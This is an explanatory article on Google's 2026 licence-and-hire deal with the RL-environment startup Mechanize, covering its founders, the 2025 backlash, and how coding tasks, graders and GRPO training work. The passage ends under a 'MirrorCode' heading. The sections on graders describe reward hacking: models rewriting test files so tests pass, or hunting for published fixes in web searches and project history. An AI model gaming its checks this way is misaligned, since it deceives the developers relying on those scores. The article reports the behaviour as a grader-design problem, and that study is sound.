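# Google's 2026 deal for the staff and technology of the AI coding startup Mechanize

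## What the deal was, and what a reader needs to know first

In August 2026 Google was in talks to hire part of the staff of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people, and to license its technology. Mechanize builds tasks and scoring programs that AI companies use to train and test their models' coding. Business Insider reported the talks on 5 August, citing four people familiar with them who put the deal at more than $1.5 billion, and both companies declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*. On 11 September, US time, Business Insider reported that Google had completed the deal. By then Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu listed Google DeepMind as his employer, and Mechanize expected to continue without its founding team, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology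 site IT Home (IT之家). The article gives no final price, only the $1.5 billion that Google is believed to have discussed earlier.

According to Business Insider's sources, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and sign a non-exclusive licence, which would let Google use the startup's technology while leaving Mechanize free to license it to others. This is usually called a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acquihire. Google did not buy the company, although headlines said so. One of them, 金融界's *谷歌洽谈收购，AI编码创企Mechanize，估值超15亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese finance site, reads in English roughly as "Google in talks to acquire AI coding startup Mechanize, valued at over $1.5 billion", but the text under it also describes a hiring and licensing deal. A buyer of the whole company could have stopped it from selling to anyone else, whereas an independent Mechanize with a non-exclusive licence can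 go on supplying Google's competitors.

### Coding agents, and why they earn so much

A coding agent is an AI model that does a whole programming job by itself over many steps, reading files, writing code, running it and correcting it. Older coding assistants mostly proposed the next few lines while a programmer typed. According to the research firm Sacra, a developer using Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic, gives it a task such as fixing a bug. The agent then reads the repository (the project's full collection of files), edits it, runs commands and tests, and produces a set of changes for the developer to review.

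Claude Code began as a side project by Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee. So many of his colleagues started using it that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it, Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Claude Code's main rival is OpenAI's Codex. Google's competing product is Antigravity, a coding platform run by Varun Mohan, who joined Google in 2025 through an earlier deal of the same kind.

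Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $2.5 billion in February 2026, passed $6 billion by the end of March and $10 billion by the end of April, and had reached more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a fuller copy of the article, gives weekly estimates from the data tracker TickerTrends that show growth then slowing, with revenue rising only from $14.3 billion in early July to $15.1 billion on 10 August. Codex grew about four times as fast over the last four weeks of that period, and OpenAI's head of Codex confirmed 20 million weekly users in August. That count may include people who use a sister product, ChatGPT Work, for things other than programming, which makes it unreliable for comparing the two agents.

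Coding's share of the AI business is harder to determine. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures of $65 billion in annualised revenue for Anthropic in July and over $40 billion for OpenAI. Combined with the tracker's numbers, these figures would put Claude Code alone at somewhat more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Coding's total share is presumably higher, since other companies pay to build programming tools on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the company's growth to a surge in business demand for Claude's coding abilities and, more recently, to a cybersecurity model.

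Programmers were an easy first market. They already work at a computer, on clear tasks, with code and tests at hand. As the DoNews article points out, it is also easier to check whether an AI has finished a job in programming than in most other office work. That ease of checking also matters a great deal for how companies train the models.

### How a lab trains a model, and what Mechanize supplies

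The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier labs, do it in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text and code. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. After pretraining, the model has learned a great deal about programming languages and can plausibly continue a piece of code, but it is not yet much good at taking a job from start to finish.

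Mid-training comes between general pretraining and the final stage that shapes behaviour. The model still learns largely by imitation, but the lab chooses the material much more carefully, to teach the skills it wants. For a coding agent, useful material includes complete records of an agent solving a problem, showing which files it opened, what it tried, what errors came back and how it responded. Mid-training gets less public attention than the other two stages, but IT之家 reports that most of the people who moved from Mechanize to Google work on it.

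In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by practising instead of copying examples. It attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the lab adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour likelier. If the task is to repair a bug, for example, the model tries many times and some attempts work. Common RL algorithms compare the attempts and strengthen whatever the successful ones did differently. Barber and Denain point out in a newsletter essay for the research institute Epoch AI that if every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing because there is nothing to compare. A useful task therefore has to be near the limit of what the model can do, and the lab needs new tasks as the model improves.

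An RL environment is a contained digital workplace, with a task and a grader, in which a model can act. For a coding task, it might hold a copy of a real project, an operating system and the usual programmer's tools. For office work, it might be an imitation spreadsheet program. The grader scores the model's attempt. It is often a set of automatic tests that the repaired code has to pass, and sometimes a second AI model that marks the work against written criteria. Writers use these terms differently. *Echoverse* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, calls the grader a "verifier" and the whole package of environment, tasks and verifier a "world". Other writers count the task as separate from the environment.

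Most of the difficulty is in the grader. If it has a flaw, a model in training may find a way to score well without doing the job, and training will then reinforce that behavior. This is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment startups and AI labs, who named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to measure and compare models. It can look just like an RL environment, and *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), a post on Mechanize's site, treats the two as essentially interchangeable. Its example asks a model to write from scratch an emulator, a program that imitates another machine, for the Game Boy Advance handheld games console. Among other checks, the grader feeds recorded button presses to the emulator and compares its picture, frame by frame, with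 that of a trusted emulator. People use a benchmark's score to assess the model, whereas RL training uses the score to adjust it. A company that can write good tasks and fair graders can therefore sell both to people who train models and to people who evaluate them, and Google reportedly wanted the Mechanize recruits for evaluation as well as development.

Mechanize says it builds RL environments, sells them to the leading AI labs, and does not train models itself. The labs run the training on their own computers with their own methods. A lab can use a purchased environment for RL, use it as a benchmark, or have a model attempt the tasks and keep the successful attempts as examples for mid-training. RL is by far the main use. One employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Suppliers do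 not always know which use a customer intends.

Mechanize is one of many suppliers. Some labs build environments themselves, and older firms that used to sell data labelled by human workers now sell environments too. In July 2026 one such firm, Mercor, bought an environment builder named Deeptune. Mercor had a network of more than five million experts to write tasks and graders, and Deeptune made the software in which the tasks run (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The blog post announcing the purchase argued that the constraint on progress had shifted to the environments. This is probably more than sales talk, because Barber and Denain also call making tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and their interviewees included researchers on the buying side.

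### The companies involved

Google develops its Gemini models in its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, where Besiroglu went. On 5 August, the day of the first Mechanize story, Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff from Pichai and Demis Hassabis about new leadership roles. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, but Google's technical position was weaker. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that week that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) cited rankings by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Google's best released model trailed those of several competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI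 startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google's coding agents were generally considered inferior to Claude Code and Codex.

Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, three researchers from Epoch AI, founded Mechanize in April 2025. Besiroglu had also co-founded Epoch, which published Barber and Denain's essay. They started with programming, but *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gave the company's aim as "the full automation of the economy". A year later, investors valued the company at $500 million. A few months after that, Google was reportedly prepared to spend three times that amount without acquiring it.

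Google was trying to catch up with its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. They are also the kind of customer Mechanize means when it refers to the leading labs, though it keeps the details of its commercial work confidential.

### Dates

- 17 April 2025: Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announce Mechanize.
- July 2025: Google hires Varun Mohan and some of his staff from the coding startup Windsurf and licenses its technology, as reported by Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo, in *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP*.
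- 24 April 2026: Mechanize announces that it has raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, a date recorded in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*.
- 2 May 2026: Mechanize publishes GBA Eval, its Game Boy Advance benchmark.
- 5 August 2026: Business Insider reports the talks between Google and Mechanize; PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding* relays the hire-and-license terms. Google announces the change of leadership at DeepMind the same day.
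- 25 August 2026: the deal is still only a possibility in Gonzales (2026), in *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*, although Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile dates his move to DeepMind to August.
- 11 September 2026: Business Insider reports that Google has completed the deal. More than ten Mechanize engineers have reportedly joined DeepMind as well.

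## April 2025: a company founded to automate all work

### Epoch AI and the people who left it

Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI, an institute that began in 2022 as Epoch, with a team of seven. It set out to study trends in machine learning and to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. By 2025 it kept public databases of AI models and hardware, tested new models and built benchmarks. The best known of these benchmarks is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

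Seven weeks after the Mechanize announcement, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, explained the nonprofit's position in *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that Epoch exists to inform the public and takes no side on whether advancing AI is good, a question that divides its staff. It will do work that speeds AI up or slows it down, as long as the main purpose is public understanding. Its benchmark work required much the same skills as building RL environments, and it had already piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work.

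Barnett had already left Epoch when the three announced their company on 17 April 2025. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) in Fortune. Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize, so a fourth person presumably went with the founders.

In the announcement, Barnett and colleagues named their investors as Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, and his investing partner Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel; Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic; and Marcus Abramovitch. *You Better Mechanize*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes a version of the announcement that also lists Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The version now on the company's site omits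 Dean, and it is unclear why, or whether he kept a stake. If the version Zvi quoted was right, Dean had a stake in Mechanize more than a year before its talks with Google, though that is not evidence that he took part in them. According to The Next Web, he left Google to start his own company just before the talks became public.

### The argument for automating ordinary work

The announcement is only a few paragraphs long. The founders explained their reasoning afterwards, first on Patel's podcast and then in essays on the company's site.

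They open by claiming that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs, not from "geniuses in a data center". That phrase echoes Amodei, who has described a future in which huge numbers of AI researchers compress decades of science into a few years. Besiroglu and Erdil doubted this and, by Zvi's account, told Patel that a shortage of good reasoning is not what holds the economy back. They also thought AI research had advanced mostly because companies used more computing power, so automating the researchers would achieve less than people expect. Zvi found this absurd, arguing that good reasoning is how people get past all the other obstacles.

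By the summer of 2026, coding agents were earning enough that the bet on ordinary work looked good commercially. On the podcast, the founders had expected AI to earn $100 billion a year fairly soon, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed that mark by July. The founders had not considered that amount remarkable, though $500 billion would have impressed them. However, their claim compared the value of automating ordinary work with that of automating research, for which there is no similar figure.

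The research side may also matter more than they allowed. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark works for a company that would profit from this, though he says he holds the view reluctantly. If he is right, automated research could be worth far more than researchers' salaries suggest, because it would speed up the automation of everything else. The two sides also overlap, since an agent that can write software for a bank can write it for an AI lab, and Mechanize decided to start with programming.

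According to the announcement, models could not yet do these jobs in April 2025 because they were unreliable, lost track of long material, struggled to act independently and could not carry out long plans. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that AIs already beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet anyone who used Claude Code had to supervise it very closely.

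They blamed a lack of suitable training data. They conceded that AI systems learn much less efficiently than a human brain, but said past attempts to handcraft better algorithms had mostly lost out to methods that used more computing power and data. The internet had supplied enough text for models to master language, but nothing comparable for learning to do a job. They asked readers to imagine training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on all the text that existed in 1980. Even with enough computing power, they argued, there would not have been nearly enough text.

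Much of that list of failings was out of date by late 2026, at least for programming. Mechanize's own Game Boy benchmark would have been pointless for a model that could not follow a long plan. The company had also come to depend on coding agents. On a page for job applicants, it warned that they would spend most of their time prompting these agents and little of it writing code, because "humans writing code is too slow". This matches a forecast in the May 2025 essay that AIs would soon write the vast majority of code without most engineers losing their jobs right away. The founders compared the change to the arrival of compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions. Compilers took over nearly all the writing of machine code but left plenty of work for programmers.

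It is harder to say whether data was the missing ingredient. The improvement is what one would expect if the founders were right, but the labs were also using more computing power and changing their training methods during those months. The better coding agents alone do not show which of these factors caused the improvement.

The founders' remedy was to build the missing data. A lab would first train a model on records of professionals doing a job, so that it succeeded at least some of the time, and then let it practise in RL environments. The environments of 2025 were poor places to learn, in their view. The standard connection to Slack, the workplace chat program, offered agents no search and no notifications, and most environments could not handle several agents working together. Erdil and colleagues admitted that RL tended to produce models that were good at the tasks they had practised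 and little else. They expected this to change as environments became richer and more varied, much as pretraining on more text had produced more general models. Eventually a model would learn on the job as people do, without custom environments or graders. (If so, complete success would leave Mechanize with little to sell.)

This part of the argument has the least support, since it rests largely on an analogy with pretraining. The founders themselves saw the main practical difficulty. Tests can show whether code works, but it is much harder to score whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who does not quite know what they want. Kevin Roose, who interviewed the founders for the New York Times, doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your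 Job ‘as Fast as Possible'* quotes his remark with approval.

Events up to late 2026 do little to answer him. Besiroglu said in April 2025 that the company would begin with white-collar work in general, but within weeks the founders narrowed this to software. Mechanize's homepage later gave software engineering as the company's current focus and "all valuable work" as its long-term goal. Replication training, the founders' later proposal to have models rebuild existing programs, is also a method for software. So the case for environments is fairly strong in programming, where customers kept buying them, but mostly untested in the rest of the economy.

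US workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total, and workers worldwide about $60 trillion, which Barnett and colleagues called an "absurdly large" market. These totals are a reasonable measure of how much paid work there is to automate, but a much weaker guide to what an AI company could earn. They include cleaning, building and nursing, which would need robots. Competition between AI suppliers would also push the price of automated work far below the wage it replaced, and most of the saving would go to customers. Mechanize's revenue is tied to these totals even less directly, because it sells training material to the companies that sell the AI.

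The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026 was about 0.6% of the US wage bill, and some of it came from people using AI for things nobody would have paid a worker to do. The founders could fairly answer that wages are too low a measure, since they expect automation to make the economy grow explosively and create goods that don't exist yet. But then the $18 trillion figure only illustrates scale and should count for little in valuing the company.

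### The objections of 2025

The announcement drew immediate anger, much of it from people who worked on AI risk and had regarded the founders as colleagues, or at least as people in a related field.

Some of them objected on behalf of workers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, praised the founders' work at Epoch but thought automating most labour would be "a huge loss for most humans". The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised a political worry called gradual disempowerment. Ordinary people have influence partly because companies and governments need their work and their taxes. If AI does the work, people could lose that influence even if no AI ever rebels, and Kulveit saw no plan for preventing it.

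The complaint reached more people in June, when Besiroglu told Roose that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Roose opens his article, which The Star also ran as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), by saying that most tech executives used to have "the decency to lie about it" and talk about helping workers.

Other critics were more concerned with safety. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Adam Scholl thought the company's goal was one of the most harmful anyone could pursue, and asked whether the founders were simply not worried about AI causing a catastrophe. Aguirre said that replacing workers and setting off runaway growth in machine intelligence were "inextricably linked".

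Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, partly defended the company. He wanted the industry to build specialised AI for particular kinds of work instead of a general superintelligence, and he saw Mechanize as a step in that direction. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this was one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. The announcement promised agents that could pursue long, vaguely defined tasks, work with others and change plans when something went wrong. Ngo thought AI would be slowest to acquire this kind of independence, and that Mechanize was pushing directly towards it. The announcement's wording supports Ngo's view much more than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Mechanize later narrowed its focus to software, the area that most worried its critics because AI companies run on software. Chris Leong, writing on the Effective Altruism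 Forum, a site for debating how to do the most good, called the move even more irresponsible than the original plan.

The remaining complaint was about Epoch. According to Dyos, one X user told Besiroglu that the new company more or less confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of frontier models. Ngo found it jarring that people who had built evaluations as a public good would use that work to speed up AI. Leong argued that a forecasting institute needs staff who disagree about AI and outsiders who share information with it freely. He worried that if the staff who are less afraid of AI leave to make money from what they have learned, people will stop sharing, and funders who care about AI risk will have less reason to support the institute.

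How far the founders betrayed anyone depends on what they had led people to expect. Besiroglu told Ngo that they had never been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed, saying they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed and pointed to public statements, including one in which Sevilla said he took AI risks seriously. That is decent evidence about Sevilla, but it does not show much about the three people who left.

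In June Sevilla responded for Epoch AI. He wrote that Epoch's purpose is not to launch companies, but that staff naturally move on to different things. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. If former staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Sevilla wrote, it might negotiate a fair price with them. He did not say whether it had done so with Mechanize, which was what the critics most needed to know. Epoch's reputation had already suffered over FrontierMath. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, and Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding to the mathematicians who wrote them only if they asked, which Sevilla called a mistake.

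Leong's prediction about money has not come true. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had been Epoch's main funder since 2022. It is the largest grant on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports a good deal of work on AI risk, gave $451,000 the same month. Both funders have long worried about AI, and they evidently still thought Epoch worth funding. The grants don't show whether researchers at the labs and elsewhere now tell Epoch less than they used to.

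### The founders' replies

The founders gave their fullest public answer in October 2025, in the essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that full automation will happen whatever anyone decides, and that this is good news. Nearly all of the essay is about the first claim.

The founders begin with the history of invention, arguing that each technology depends on earlier ones and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated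 farms, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, much as in Spain. The founders conclude that people discover technologies in an order that nobody chooses.

They then address the obvious counterexamples. The United States held back nuclear power, but coal and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The world has so far refrained from cloning humans, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They argue that AI resembles nuclear weapons because it offers large, quick gains and a country that went without it would fall behind.

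They also argue that society cannot stop at tools that assist workers. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms on their own. They conclude that companies that keep a human in the process will lose to fully automated competitors.

This is a serious reply to people who hope that AI will always need human partners, and the growth of coding agents since then has, if anything, strengthened it. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects its determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. The founders' examples are compatible with his view. They show that several people tend to arrive at an invention at about the same time, but a society could still bring one technology forward by ten years and hold another back. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that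 delay and regulation may be possible.

That concession matters because most of the critics were objecting to the speed. Elmore's organisation wants a pause, and Kulveit objected to automating everything as soon as possible with no plan for what follows. If automation is coming anyway, Mechanize can only change when it comes, and the founders have to show that sooner is better. It also follows from their history that somebody else would soon have built similar environments, so Mechanize can do less good and less harm than either side tends to suggest.

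The essay spends two short paragraphs on whether sooner is better. The founders write that automation would bring great material abundance, medical cures that could extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They expect these benefits to far exceed the costs, though they do not say what the costs are. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who is more sympathetic than most to the idea that technology shapes society, noticed the imbalance and set this claim aside because the founders had offered no evidence for it.

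Besiroglu had said a little more about workers in April, in remarks to TechCrunch that Dyos quotes. He thought wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform. This may well be true while automation is partial, but the fully automated economy that Mechanize was founded to bring about has no such roles, and in October the founders themselves called the hope of a lasting place for human labour mistaken. His second point is stronger. People also live on rents, dividends and government welfare, so lower wages need not make them poorer. But someone who owns no property or shares would then depend entirely on welfare, and so on a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit was warning about roughly this situation, and neither the interview nor the essay contains a reply to him.

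Barnett answered the safety objection more directly in the comments under Leong's post. He thought a "software singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, was unlikely, so he saw automating software engineering as valuable mainly because programmers earn a large and growing share of white-collar wages. He added that he would probably favour the work even if he expected a singularity, because faster AI progress would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them.

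Leong answered that Barnett was risking catastrophe for small gains, and suspected that the real reason for not waiting was the chance to make money from the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found it implausible that Mechanize was the best thing to do on altruistic grounds, even for someone who shared the founders' views, partly because a more effective project probably existed and partly because cooperating with people who disagree has value.

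In 2025 Besiroglu and Erdil did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote employee does until 2040 to 2045. They reasoned that the computing power behind the leading models had grown about ten-billion-fold in ten years and could perhaps grow another thousandfold before it became too expensive, so breakthroughs would come more slowly. Zvi thought they were badly wrong but granted that the company made sense if they were right. If superintelligence is decades away, practical automation mostly gets useful things done sooner, but if it is close, the same work leaves less time to make superintelligence safe.

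By late 2026 the founders' long timeline looked doubtful. On the podcast they had guessed that AI would learn to act independently in three to five years, but within about a year and a half coding agents had become one of the industry's main sources of income. Clark's forecast for automated AI research is also more than a decade earlier than their date for the remote worker. Barnett meant his argument to hold even if AI improved much faster than he expected, so none of this refutes it. But the argument now depends almost entirely on his judgement that faster AI would do no great long-term harm, which his critics had disputed from the start.

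## 2025 to spring 2026: how Mechanize makes and sells training tasks

### Inside one coding environment

Mechanize sells automatically graded programming exercises, though its founders talk of automating the economy. The company tells job applicants to think of a task as a take-home test for a coding agent. Each task has a prompt, a workspace, enough time to build something complicated, and a grader.

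Suppose the exercise concerns an online shop whose software sometimes applies a discount twice. The prompt describes the fault as customer service might report it and asks for a repair. The shop's code sits in a container, a sealed package that also holds the operating system and every library the code needs, so each attempt starts from the same state and can't damage anything outside. The environment's builder decides whether the model can do more than edit files and run commands, such as use the internet or put questions to a simulated colleague. When the model has finished, the grader runs tests that failed before the repair, to check that the fault is fixed. It also runs tests that already passed, to check that the repair hasn't broken something else, such as the checkout.

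Labs can produce simple exercises like this almost automatically. Open-source projects keep a record of every change their programmers accepted, and many of those changes fixed a bug and added a test for it. A lab can restore the project to its state before the fix, give the model the bug report and use the programmers' test as the grader. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that did this. It kept a task only if at least one test failed without the human fix and every such test passed with it. Of about 450,000 recorded changes, 21,336 (under 5%) passed the filters. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Another method, SWE-smith, starts from working code and has a model or a simple program add bugs to it.

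Barnett said in September 2025 that Mechanize would supply a small number of robust environments, in contrast to the many simple ones from larger data firms, according to AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025). Its ideal task is difficult for several reasons at once. A model might have to track down a subtle display error while questioning a simulated client about what the screen should look like, or test a new feature and report whatever is wrong with it. New employees tend to make their tasks too easy because they underestimate what coding agents can do when they can keep trying and see the results. Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

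### What a model learns from eight attempts

The reason for wanting hard tasks, and for worrying so much about graders, lies in the arithmetic of RL. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expected the largest labs to go on using private variants of an older relative, PPO. In GRPO the model attempts the same task several times, the grader gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

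advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the discount bug and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the choices in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. In the basic method, the number applies to the whole attempt, so an unnecessary step in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the repair. The effects on useless steps tend to cancel out only over many attempts and tasks.

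Now suppose a third attempt passes by cheating. The model leaves the bug alone and rewrites the test file so that every test succeeds, as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did in 2025. The mean rises to 0.375, and all three passes get +1.29 because the algorithm can't distinguish the cheat from the honest repairs. The cheat also weakens the training signal from the two honest repairs, which would each have earned +1.73 without it.

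| Result of eight attempts | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passes | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 pass | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 pass, one by cheating | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| All pass or all fail | 1 or 0 | no signal | no signal |

In the last row every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the lab has wasted its computing.

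A rare success therefore carries the most weight, but a small group of attempts often won't contain one. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain a success about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. This fits Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted tasks that a model could already solve 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested retiring a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. The founder of one environment startup was wary of tasks that had not been solved by any model or by a person working without the answer, since these might be impossible.

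The same arithmetic makes cheating most harmful on the hardest tasks. If only one attempt passes, and it passes by cheating, that attempt gets +2.65 in a group of eight and nearly +8 in a group of 64, and the task teaches the model only to cheat.

### Why graders take most of the labour

At Mechanize, one engineer owns a task from the first idea to submission, which usually takes about a week. The engineer spends most of that week finding out what is wrong with the grader, which is harder than coming up with the task and writing the grader's first version.

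Mechanize combines two methods of marking an AI model's work. The first is ordinary tests written by an engineer, which give the same result every time. But a test has to call a function or look for a file by name, so the prompt must spell out details that a client would normally leave to the programmer. The second method is to have another AI model mark the work against written criteria. That model can accept a good solution that nobody foresaw, but it may give the same work different marks on different days.

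Graders can wrongly fail good work as well as pass bad work. In one of the company's examples, the prompt required the model to push its work to the main branch, the project's primary copy. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed to that copy's main branch, so the grader checked the original, found no change and gave a zero. In another, the grader required a specific parameter name that the model had no way to determine. Mistakes like these would harm training, because a correct repair that scores zero gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid it.

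To catch such errors, the engineer reads many attempts by leading models and explains in writing why they fail. The failure has to reveal something the model can't do. For instance, Mechanize values cases where a model settles an ambiguous design question without asking the people who would have objected, or writes English text directly into a program that has to appear in several languages. Such failures are also hard to grade with an ordinary test, which helps explain why the work is slow.

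Cheating is harder to anticipate. Models have searched the web for a published solution, or looked through a project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader resistant takes "many many iterations" and was still a top priority, even though models had become less prone to cheat over the previous year. Patel and Kourabi observed that engineers often discover a loophole only after a model has used it. Security measures also don't solve the problem the founders had already acknowledged, that tests reward a messy repair as much as one that is easy to maintain.

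### Replication training

If RL needs an enormous number of tasks, as the founders thought, a week of skilled work per task is a serious obstacle. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 20 June 2025) compared the RL of the time with language models before OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers used to train a model on general text and then adjust it separately for each job. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could pick up a new job from a few examples in the prompt, often outperforming the specially adjusted models. The founders expected RL to produce similarly adaptable models once labs trained on thousands of different environments instead of a few.

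They estimated how much practice this would take by the time a person would need to do the tasks. DeepSeek's R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, or about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Increasing that a thousandfold, to about what frontier labs then used for pretraining, would require some 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which the founders rounded to 10,000. They estimated that making the game *Grand Theft Auto V* took roughly the same amount of human work.

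The estimate assumes that labs would keep attempting each task as many times, and reusing tasks as often, as DeepSeek did. A lab that attempted each task twice as many times would need only half as many tasks for the same computing budget. The founders admitted they had little data on this, so 10,000 years is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The founders proposed making tasks from software that already exists. In replication training, the model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write its own version, and the grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. The founders suggested starting with small command-line tools (programs run by typing commands) and moving on to websites, professional software and games. This approach is attractive because the original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to decide what counts as good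 work for each new task. GPT-3's pretraining similarly relied on internet text that people had already written.

Barnett and colleagues thought such tasks would teach models to read instructions closely, notice their own mistakes and keep working through projects that would take a person a month. They conceded that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers are seldom asked to copy something exactly. They also doubted that replication would be enough to automate labour, since a model might become an excellent programmer but remain a poor manager.

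Skill at copying programs may not carry over to other work, which is the weak point of this approach. GPT-3's training text covered nearly everything people write about, while copying tasks are all one kind of job, however many there are. In each task, somebody has already decided what the program should do. Making that decision with a vague or mistaken client is a good deal of what makes a programmer's work difficult. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees had already seen limited transfer elsewhere. One founder said mathematics tasks were easy to produce but improved a model's other abilities less than some alternatives did.

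There was also scepticism about the timing. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* expressed doubt that rapidly expanding RL on software engineering would push AI progress well above its existing trend. People who disagreed kept replying that the environments so far had been bad and that good ones would bring a jump in progress. That reply is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame the environments after any disappointing round of training and wait for the next round.

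Mechanize does not seem to have relied only on copying existing software. Its Game Boy Advance benchmark is close to the original idea, but the tasks it describes to applicants involve questioning clients and following a project's conventions. Copying software exactly would require little of either skill.

### MirrorCode

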